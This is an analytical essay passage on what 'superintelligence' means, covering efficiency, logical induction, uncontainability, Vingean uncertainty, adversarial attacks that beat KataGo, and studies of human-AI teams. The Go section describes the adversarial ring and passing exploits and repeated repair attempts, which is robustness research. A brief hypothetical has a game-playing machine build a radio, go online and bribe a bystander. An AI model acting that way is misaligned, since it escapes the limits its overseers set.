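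This makes instrumental efficiency useful for checking stories about superintelligence, including the ones Pinker mocks. If the plot depends on the machine missing something a reader would spot after five minutes' thought, then either the machine isn't efficient or the writer has made a mistake.

Instrumental efficiency doesn't require omnipotence either. A chess program that takes over a hopeless position will lose to a good player, but it is still efficient if nobody could have suggested better moves. Likewise, a machine locked in an empty room might have no way to get out, but it would still be efficient as long as we couldn't think of a way out that it had missed.

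Good examples are much rarer for plans than for beliefs. A share price sums up what traders believe about a company, but nobody can pay a stock market to design a nuclear reactor and be confident that no engineer could improve the design. Arbital also denies that corporations are efficient, since outsiders can often see a mistake years before the company corrects it. One reader of the entry suggested Google Maps as an example but soon withdrew it, guessing that directions that look stupid really are stupid about 40% of the time.

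Chess programs come closer. Arbital advises ordinary players to treat a modern program as efficient, which means assuming they have missed something when its move looks like a blunder. But the entry doesn't extend this advice to grandmasters with hours to think, who may sometimes find a better move than the program.

### A minimum standard

A machine can be efficient relative to us without being any better than us. If you had a twin who knew everything you know and reasoned exactly as you do, neither of you could predict the other's errors. Arbital says that an agent efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain is "almost surely superintelligent". This is plausible, because a single mind would have to match the best chemist, the best general and the best investor. But matching them would not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires greatly exceeding human performance.

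For beliefs, we can add a measure of distance. Let *h* be our own estimate, made before we hear the machine's. If the machine is efficient, its errors are unrelated to anything we know, including how far its estimate is from ours. On average, then,

(*x* − *h*)² = (*x* − *e*)² + (*e* − *h*)²

If an efficient machine's typical error is 4 and its estimates typically differ from ours by 3, our typical error must be 5, because 4² + 3² = 5². (Here "typical" means the square root of the average square.) So the further the machine's estimates are from ours, the worse ours must be. The same formula splits a Brier score into irreducible and avoidable error, but here the machine's forecast replaces the best possible one, so we don't need to know what the best possible forecast is. Your twin would always agree with you, so the distance between your estimates would be zero.

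Efficiency also assumes that the machine has the same information as its judges. If you have eaten porridge every day for ten years, and a superintelligence that knows nothing about you guesses toast because most of your neighbours eat toast, you can predict its mistake, but that isn't evidence that you are more intelligent. Arbital allows for this by excluding private information from its share-price example. But the exclusion makes the standard hard to apply in war and business, where opponents try hard to keep secrets from each other.

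To judge an agent's instrumental efficiency, we also need to know its goals. A chess program that gives away its queen hasn't made a mistake if its goal is to lose. Every sequence of actions perfectly serves some goal, such as the goal of performing those actions. Without independent evidence of an agent's goals, we could therefore excuse any blunder by supposing that it had a different goal. We have that evidence for chess programs, because programmers build them to win. It is harder to say what goals a large language model has, or whether they stay the same from one conversation to the next.

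A reader of Arbital's entry offered a proof that every superintelligence is efficient. It has two premises:

- An AI won't knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
- A superintelligence is by definition better than people at every task, including the task of predicting its own remaining errors.

Suppose people could predict one of its errors. By the second premise, the superintelligence could predict that error too, and by the first, it would already have corrected it, so there would be no error left to predict.

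The second premise assumes almost everything the proof is meant to establish. If being better at predicting errors means catching every error that people catch, then a superintelligence is efficient by definition. If it only means catching more errors than people do, the conclusion doesn't follow. A proofreader who finds 99 of the 100 misprints in a book is much better than one who finds ten, but the second might still find the misprint the first missed. Bostrom's definition also allows exceptions, and predicting the machine's own errors could be one of them.

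Yudkowsky's own claim is more modest. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that many arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency. In reply, Yudkowsky calls efficiency "extremely plausible" for a mind with enough cognitive power, but concedes that it is often a stronger assumption than the argument needs.

### A market in mathematics

Mathematicians have made a similar idea precise. Standard probability theory describes an ideal reasoner who is omniscient about logic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require the ideal reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit should give the claim a probability of about 10%.

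Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who thinks a statement is 30% likely must buy or sell its shares at 30 cents. A slow process publishes a few more proofs each day. Traders decide what to buy and sell based on past prices. They can take longer to decide each day, but the time they take on day *n* can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

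Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears after ten days, the trader has risked only $5. From then on, each 50-cent share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains don't. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no trader of this kind can exploit.

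Their main theorem is that a computer program can meet this standard. The program combines more and more trading strategies into a single trader, and each day sets prices at which that trader would gain almost nothing. As a result, it reasons well in many ways. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle. If the distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the program learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Suppose also that there is an easy way to list a series of true statements, but the first takes a day to prove, the second ten days and the third a hundred. The program will eventually become nearly certain of each statement as it comes up, long before it is proved.

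The program can price even a statement whose truth depends on its own price. One example is "This sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents," which is like the lamps that always contradict a printed prediction. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, no price would work. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there must be a price at which it does neither.

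Logical induction thus describes a reasoner that is good compared with a class of rivals but far from omniscient. We can also change the class by giving the traders less time to think. They would then find fewer mistakes, so a less capable but faster reasoner could meet the standard.

But meeting the standard guarantees little about how the reasoner performs on any particular day. A logical inductor can make a predictable mistake every day for a million years, provided nobody can profit from such mistakes forever, whereas Yudkowsky's efficiency rules out predictable errors today. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their program as impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

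The program doesn't choose actions either, so it corresponds only to the epistemic half of efficiency. For the instrumental half, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a series of decisions. The agent considers a list of hypotheses, each of which includes a recommended action and a predicted reward. The agent must not keep expecting more reward than it gets. If a hypothesis's predicted reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended action, and may go on ignoring it only if the resulting rewards fall well short of the predictions.

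Suppose that in every round the agent can take either a sure payment or a bet that pays $1 if a far-off binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The sure payment changes from round to round. If the agent can't predict the digits, it will learn to bet when the payment is below 50 cents and take the payment when it is above. A theory that assumed logical omniscience would require it to calculate the digit.

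Like logical induction, this theory describes what the agent does in the long run. It also requires experiments that could be fatal. Legg and Hutter's questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth round, so an agent that tested the hypothesis "say Yes" in that round would learn nothing more. Oesterheld and colleagues exclude such cases by having the agent seek only the best reward in the current round.

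### Strategies we couldn't have listed

If an agent is efficient, we can't improve on its plan, but we might have thought of the same plan ourselves. When people worry that a superintelligence will outwit us, they often imagine a plan that nobody would have thought of. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds and so can't say with confidence what it can and can't do. On the board, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice can still be sure that it won't tip the board over.

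A machine can be containable in a domain as small as tic-tac-toe, but only if it has to stay within the game. Yudkowsky imagines one that switches its transistors on and off to make a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter than us. It may consider options that people find hard to imagine, and so surprise us even though it performs worse overall. Uncontainability alone therefore can't define superintelligence.

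An agent is strongly uncontainable if it has successful strategies that we wouldn't recognise as solutions even if we saw them beforehand. For example, a person in the tenth century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to divert a cold stream past the walls. If we gave them the blueprint for an air conditioner, however, they would have no reason to think it would work, because they wouldn't know how electricity drives a motor or how a gas cools as it expands.

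The example shows that strong uncontainability is possible, but it shows nothing about better minds. People in the tenth century had much the same brains as we do, and a bright person could have learned to understand an air conditioner. They would also have noticed the room getting colder once somebody turned it on. So people may be unable to recognise a strategy in advance but still be able to explain it later and judge its results. We would need a different argument to show that a superintelligence would have ideas that no amount of teaching could convey.

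Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, reviews arguments for expecting strong uncontainability. One is that some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and poorly understood, and people have often found surprising ways to influence each other. Another is that people in the tenth century couldn't foresee the twentieth, so ours is unlikely to be the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

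In some domains, we know enough to judge what even a superintelligence probably couldn't do. Chemists understand chemical reactions well enough to be confident that nobody, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Faster-than-light travel is also unlikely, partly because it would make it even harder to explain why no aliens have arrived. People in the tenth century had no theory of cooling that had survived millions of careful tests, so their ignorance of air conditioning is a poor guide to how wrong modern chemistry might be, though it may be a better guide to how wrong modern psychology might be.

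### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Early in his career, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer would have to be as clever as the character to know exactly what the character would think of.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point with Deep Blue. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play chess equally well by making those moves yourself. Its builders couldn't do this, but they knew it would try to win and would probably succeed. As a player gets better, it becomes harder for us to predict its moves but easier to predict the result.

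We can forecast the end of a game better than the moves that lead to it. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. At every turn, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each 5%. RandomBlue then picks a move at random according to your probabilities.

You have the same forecast for Deep Blue's next move and for RandomBlue's, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you have probably missed something and your chances are worse than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your expectations differ because you know how each player chooses its moves, and you can use this knowledge even though you can't calculate where each move will lead.

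Under Vingean uncertainty, we can still know some things about minds better than our own. We could also learn about such a mind from the things it made. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity with little loss, even if we didn't know what the machine was for. In simple domains there may be no Vingean uncertainty, because anyone who knows the best move can predict that a perfect player will make it.

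Yampolskiy turns Vinge's observation into a proof that nobody can predict exactly and consistently what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals. If a person could predict all its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

The proof assumes that if you can predict someone's decisions, you are as smart as they are, but that isn't always true. You could predict a chess program's moves by working through its instructions with pencil and paper, without being a great chess player. The proof also applies only to predicting everything a superintelligence does. We can still correctly predict that it will play the only legal move in a chess position, or that it will say 2 + 2 = 4.

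Yampolskiy accepts that we can predict better than chance, but concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible. This would follow only if safety required us to predict every action. Passengers can trust that a lift won't move with its doors open, even if they don't know which floors it will visit. He also cites Rice's theorem, under which no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a particular way. But engineers can sometimes prove that a particular program will never do a particular thing, and this doesn't require a method that works for every program.

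Yampolskiy quotes others who think we can predict a lot about a superintelligence. Bostrom expects one to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thinks we could predict much of what it will do there from the values of the people who build it. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. Bostrom's forecast is bold, since a superintelligence might have no interest in space. But he and Nielsen are both forecasting outcomes, which Yampolskiy's proof doesn't address.

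### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is a hard test for these ideas. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Google's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and free programs soon became even stronger. A top Go program ought to be a good candidate for a machine that makes no mistakes people can foresee.

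Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program they call the adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved, and it learned only from its own side of the games. When it planned ahead, it could check how KataGo's neural network would reply, but it had no access to the network's weights.

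The first adversary got KataGo to pass when KataGo seemed to have won but the adversary was ahead under the scoring system. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, choosing each move without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

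They trained another adversary against this corrected version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The new adversary won through its play on the board, by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

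Looking further ahead helps KataGo, but not enough. This table shows the results against the version without the passing rule:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on expensive home equipment.

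The adversary is terrible at ordinary Go, and amateurs beat it easily. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Cycles like this make it hard to rank minds overall. The adversary also shows that a weaker player can be uncontainable for a stronger one, since it wins with a strategy that KataGo did not predict.

People could learn the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. Wang and colleagues report that he won even after giving the bot nine free stones. With that head start, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

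KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group is safe, a player has to count the empty points beside it. KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, so it may have learned to add up the count from stone to stone. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the count can keep circling, so that the network counts the same empty points several times and rates the group as safe. In Wu's test positions, the misjudgment disappeared when he broke the ring but left the small group inside it surrounded. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation, and thought that large rings mattered in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so KataGo had had little chance to learn about them.

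In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions and two other repairs:

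| Repair | Attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, to December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings, to December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker's ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
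| Different type of network | New ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The different network was a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. If Wu's explanation were complete, the transformer should have coped with rings. Its failure suggests that learning by self-play, or some more general feature of neural networks, is part of the cause.

The repairs helped somewhat. After nine rounds of training, KataGo rarely lost to attackers it had already met, and the newly trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. But all the repaired programs still made game-losing blunders that a person wouldn't make, and people can easily teach a novice to defend against rings. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone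 Based Solvers* still cited the attacks on KataGo as evidence of imperfections in superhuman programs, although that doesn't show that the latest versions are still vulnerable.

KataGo fails both halves of Yudkowsky's standard. Someone who knows the trick and sees a ring forming can tell that KataGo's 99% estimate is far too high and see a better move that would save the ring. In his reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky assumed that an AI that wasn't efficient at chess couldn't play superhuman chess. The Go results show that this inference is unreliable, because KataGo, like the careful proofreader, misses far less than people do but still misses something they can see.

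In *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a 2024 news article that Scientific American reprinted, Wu says that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research, now says "typically superhuman". If we count positions with large rings as a separate domain, KataGo is worse than an amateur there, so it doesn't dominate people even within Go.

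A defender of efficiency can reply that KataGo isn't a general intelligence. It can't read the research, and the copies in these matches couldn't learn from one game to the next, whereas a person who lost three games to the same trick would start watching for rings. The argument for efficiency was that a superintelligence could follow any reasoning we can, and KataGo can't follow reasoning in words.

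This is a serious reply, but the repaired versions had practised against rings many times and still didn't learn the general idea that amateurs pick up quickly. The nine rounds of attack and defence were also an attempt to find weaknesses before an opponent did. A more general system might learn the idea from a single explanation, but that has to be shown for the system in question, and good average performance isn't enough to show it.

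The timing of the comparison also matters. Players and researchers had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their adversaries did. Until then, most people would have been right to treat a strange move by KataGo as a good one. Once they had seen the adversaries' games, they could predict some of its worst mistakes. KataGo could therefore stop being efficient relative to its human opponents without playing any differently, because they had used another machine to study it.

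## Can an AI be smarter than people who are using AI?

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that it isn't useful to call AI smarter than people who have AI to help them, because people can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. Kellin Pelrine beat a superhuman Go program with no computer beside him, but he used a trick he had learned from one. On their view, it would make little difference whether we credit that win to a person or to a person with a machine.

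Good compared his machine with any one person, however clever. Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare AI with people and AI working together, judged as one unit. This changes the comparison class, the group a system must outperform to count as superior.

We often judge people's abilities with their tools included. A spreadsheet adds up columns faster than any accountant, but nobody concludes that it is better at accounting, because accountants have spreadsheets. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that modern people, who can alter the planet's climate, are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that progress in AI can improve people's performance as well as AI's. For example, research done with AI might lead to better training for human forecasters.

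A person can help even an AI that is better than they are. Suppose an AI and an engineer separately estimate the cost of a bridge. The AI's typical error is £3 million and the engineer's is £4 million. If their errors are unrelated, an average weighted 64% to the AI's estimate and 36% to the engineer's has a typical error of £2.4 million. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), researchers have documented gains like this whenever they combined independent human and AI judgments statistically.

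The gain shrinks if the engineer and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best weight for the engineer's estimate is zero. If the AI were efficient relative to the engineer, the engineer could add nothing, because the AI's errors would be unrelated to anything the engineer knew.

### A contest people can't lose

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is "approximately true by construction". Any improvement in AI also improves the combination of people and AI, so it counts as an improvement to the human side.

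More precisely, the objection is that the best result people can achieve with an AI is at least as good as the result the AI achieves alone, apart from any time they waste, because they can always accept its answer unchanged. This is true however capable the AI is and however little the people know. For example, a toddler who copies a chess program's moves plays as well as the program.

The same reply points out that absorption can work in both directions. AI systems use tools too, and they learned much of what they know from human writing, so one could just as well say that AI has absorbed human intelligence, and that no person is smarter than an AI that has people's help.

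We therefore learn very little from Narayanan and Kapoor's general claim. It also assumes that people have access to the best AI and that it cooperates, but people can't use a better model that a rival keeps secret, or rely on an AI that works against them. A contest could prove their prediction about forecasting wrong, because they expect trained people to keep up with AI using only "simple automated tools", not the latest AI itself.

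The AI Futures Project compares a person using AI to a person standing on top of a train, who together are in some sense larger than either alone. The joke comes from the parody about supersized machines. The project expects the gap between people and AI to become so large that nobody will care about such combinations. A person 1.7 metres tall adds over 40% to the height of a four-metre train, but only about half a per cent to the height of the Eiffel Tower. Unlike added height, a person's input can also make a decision worse.

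That suggests a better test. An AI surpasses the human-AI system in a domain if adding people no longer improves the result. The test measures the people's added value, which is the difference between what they and the AI achieve together in practice and what the AI achieves alone.

Genewein and colleagues consider a general version of this, which they call "human obsolescence", as a definition of superintelligence. A system qualifies if it performs almost identically with and without a large group of people. They think this might be a much higher standard than their own, which compares the system with tens of thousands of experts who have the technology of 2010. If people can use AI to extend their abilities far enough, a system could beat those experts long before it stopped benefiting from human help.

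The test needs a second condition, because people add nothing to a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, yet they can play just as well without it. So the AI must also outperform the same people working without it. We also have to specify which people, since a random user may add nothing to an AI that a specialist could still improve.

### How help turns into harm

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and a person reviews every answer. The person corrects 45% of the AI's errors, but also replaces 5% of its correct answers with wrong ones. Here is what happens as the AI improves and the person stays the same:

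| AI's correct answers | Errors the person fixes | Correct answers the person spoils | Added value | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 180 | 30 | +150 | 750 |
| 800 | 90 | 40 | +50 | 850 |
| 900 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 900 |
| 980 | 9 | 49 | −40 | 940 |

The person becomes a burden without becoming any less skilled. A better AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil.

The final score keeps rising, which can hide the problem. If the person would get 700 answers right alone, they do much better with the AI in the last row. An employer who made only that comparison would miss that the AI alone would get 40 more answers right than the two together.

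If a person fixes a share *c* of the AI's errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, they stop adding value when the AI's accuracy reaches *c*/(*c* + *s*). Here *c* is 0.45 and *s* is 0.05, so the break-even accuracy is 90%. A good system's remaining errors may be the hardest to spot. If the person could fix only 20% of them, the break-even accuracy would fall to 80%. If they still fixed 45% of the errors but learned to spoil only 1% of the correct answers, it would rise to about 98%.

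A sensible person would stop overriding the AI once it passed the break-even point, and their added value would then stay at zero. But they would have to know that the AI had passed that point, which is hard without a list of the right answers.

### The rise and end of mixed chess teams

In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. In 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue, he tried a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. He drew the first match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. People called these teams of a human and a computer centaurs. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were much weaker players than the grandmasters, but they were very good at using their computers.

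This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since skill at using chess programs replaced skill at chess, but the mixed teams' advantage didn't last. *AI is Not Normal Technology* estimates that people stopped adding anything around 2013, although Kasparov was still defending mixed teams in 2017. That date is one critic's estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that in chess, a person on a mixed team can now "hardly do better than simply deferring to AI".

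They see chess as an exception because, unlike most work, it rewards high-speed calculation. When a real-world task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people automate that part with a narrow tool and keep control of the rest.

Even in chess, AI's advantage comes partly from better judgment, not only from speed. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second. It won because it was better at judging which positions were worth examining. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds the example of predicting protein shapes, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The researchers who reached 40% already had computers and specialised software, so AlphaFold beat a human-AI system with older tools. However, people built AlphaFold, and once they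 had it, the human-AI system could reach about 90% too.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the largest early review of human-AI teams. It combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

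The differences are measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary, so that experiments with different scoring systems can be compared. People with AI outscored people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the teams scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, so on average it would have been better to use only the stronger partner.

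The average conceals two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both of them, by 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. One research group had run the same experiment on different tasks, with the same kind of participants and equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
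| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little idea which of the AI's answers to overrule.

In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so people could override good answers. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Those teams did slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The review also excluded tasks that neither could do alone, where a team might be most valuable.

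*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the same studies and found that most gave people no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Teams tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when people got both feedback on their answers and explanations from the AI. This fits the arithmetic above, in which someone who learns not to change the AI's correct answers stays useful for longer. But the studies differed in many other ways, so the feedback may not have caused the improvement.

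Most of the systems in the 2024 review were older kinds of AI that didn't generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. This loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so there is no good evidence that teams have got worse. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work.

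The new review's second result rests on only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed papers. Because peer review is slow, most of the experiments probably used AI well behind the best systems of late 2026.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports the more encouraging result that people using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. People answered 55.5% of the questions correctly on their own, and with GPT-4o they improved even on questions that it couldn't answer by itself. The table of 1,000 answers leaves this possibility out, because in it a person can only accept or replace the AI's answer. In a conversation, a wrong answer may still contain a fact or a method that helps someone find the right one.

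The result shows that people could add value to GPT-4o, but that is an old model, so the result doesn't show that they still can. The reviews don't show that people have nothing to add either, because they cover typical participants in typical experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that a skilled team that had worked with an AI for a year would do better.

### Eleven days in Lean

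A large mathematical project helps show what people contribute to advanced AI. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Mathematicians expected that rewriting it so the program Lean could check every step would take years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of copies of its model Claude had done it in 11 days. The copies wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

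People contributed little mathematics during those 11 days. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who ran the project, occasionally told the agents what to do next, such as to "push" a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur, but no human mathematician had to supply the missing steps.

But the first attempts had failed. The agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators had designed. It records which theorems depend on which others, so that many agents can work at once without losing track of the work, and it lets them search for results that others have proved. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab where some of the platform's designers work, says that Prove2Me made the proof possible. The lab has an interest in crediting the platform, and nobody reports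 a controlled trial with and without it, but Anthropic's account of the failed attempts supports the claim.

How much people contributed therefore depends on how far back we count. They added little once the successful run began. Counting from a little earlier includes Prove2Me, without which the agents had been failing. Counting from earlier still includes Wiles's proof, which the agents followed in simplified form, and the library of checked mathematics they built on. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, and everything about what this kind of checking can now do.

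A fair test would let both the AI and people use the tools and knowledge that people have already produced. When an engineer uses calculus, we don't give Newton part of the credit. By the same standard, the designers of Prove2Me added a great deal to this project, but unless they improved the platform again, they would add less to the next one because the agents would already have it.

### Companies and crowds

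People also combine with each other, and a large company can do most things better than any one of its employees. Some writers conclude that large companies are already superintelligences. Arbital rejects this because companies aren't efficient. For example, a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons a plan that investors had long known to be a mistake.

Such mistakes can last for years because the people who notice them can't profit from correcting them. An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it, which pushes the price down, but an investor who thinks the chief executive is incompetent usually can't replace them.

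Christiano replied that this misses the point of the comparison, because we can learn about AI from companies even if they aren't smarter than people in every way. He thinks an idealised company is a better starting point for imagining an AI than an idealised person, and that many ways of getting AI systems to pursue the right aims would also work on organisations. Yudkowsky answered that efficiency is useful because it separates superintelligences from much weaker things that people treat as equally worrying.

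Arbital's conclusion seems right, but efficiency is a poor reason for it, because KataGo isn't efficient either and is still far better at Go than people. A more direct reason is that a company can't do everything its best rivals can. It may outdo any one person at most tasks, but not the rest of humanity, which includes all the other companies.

Companies and crowds don't beat individuals at everything. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played a game of chess against Kasparov over the internet, voting on each move, and lost. Adding people helps most when they can divide up the work, and nobody has found a good way to do that when choosing a chess move.

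*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, rates AI systems by how many people they can outperform and how much time those people have. Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI (artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI has to found a company or make a scientific discovery. Ngo also defines a (*t*, *n*)-AGI, which beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year.

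The scale replaces the vague "greatly exceeds" with two numbers. A reader objected that the scale ignores preparation. The physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory in one second, but only because he has thought about the subject for decades. Ngo thought it unfair to choose questions that suit one expert's private research, since an AI could equally choose questions that no person could answer in a second. Another reader pointed out that becoming a surgeon takes longer than a year, so a system could beat every expert at one-year tasks and still be unable to learn a new profession as people can.

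Ngo's definition also doesn't specify whether the people may use AI. If they may, the standard rises with every advance in AI. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the technology at 2010 levels. Neither standard is harder in every respect. If Genewein and colleagues' group has 20,000 experts, it would do 200,000 person-years of work over ten years, while Ngo's group would do eight billion in one year, or 40,000 times as much. But only the smaller group could finish an experiment that takes five years.

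### Skill, goals and authority

People can be essential to a project without adding intelligence to it. Suppose a couple asks an architect for a house and mentions that one of them uses a wheelchair. Knowing this will help the architect design a better house, but the couple has only said what they want, not how to design it. To test whether people add skill to an AI, we should give the AI the same instructions and information they have at the start, then see whether they can improve on its work.

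Genewein and colleagues decline to adopt the obsolescence definition partly because a very powerful system would still need people to get it to produce things they find worthwhile, even if they could add nothing to its thinking. In the Fermat project, choosing the theorem was a decision about goals. Telling the agents which part to prove next was a small contribution of skill, because the goal was already fixed.

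People often find out what they want only when they see a draft. A client who hates the first design is revealing a preference and also doing some of the design work. The better an AI is at asking the right questions beforehand, the less of this work the client will have to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and overseeing it. They may well be right, but this could happen even if AI alone outperformed people using AI in every domain. The growth of such work would therefore be weak evidence that people were still adding skill.

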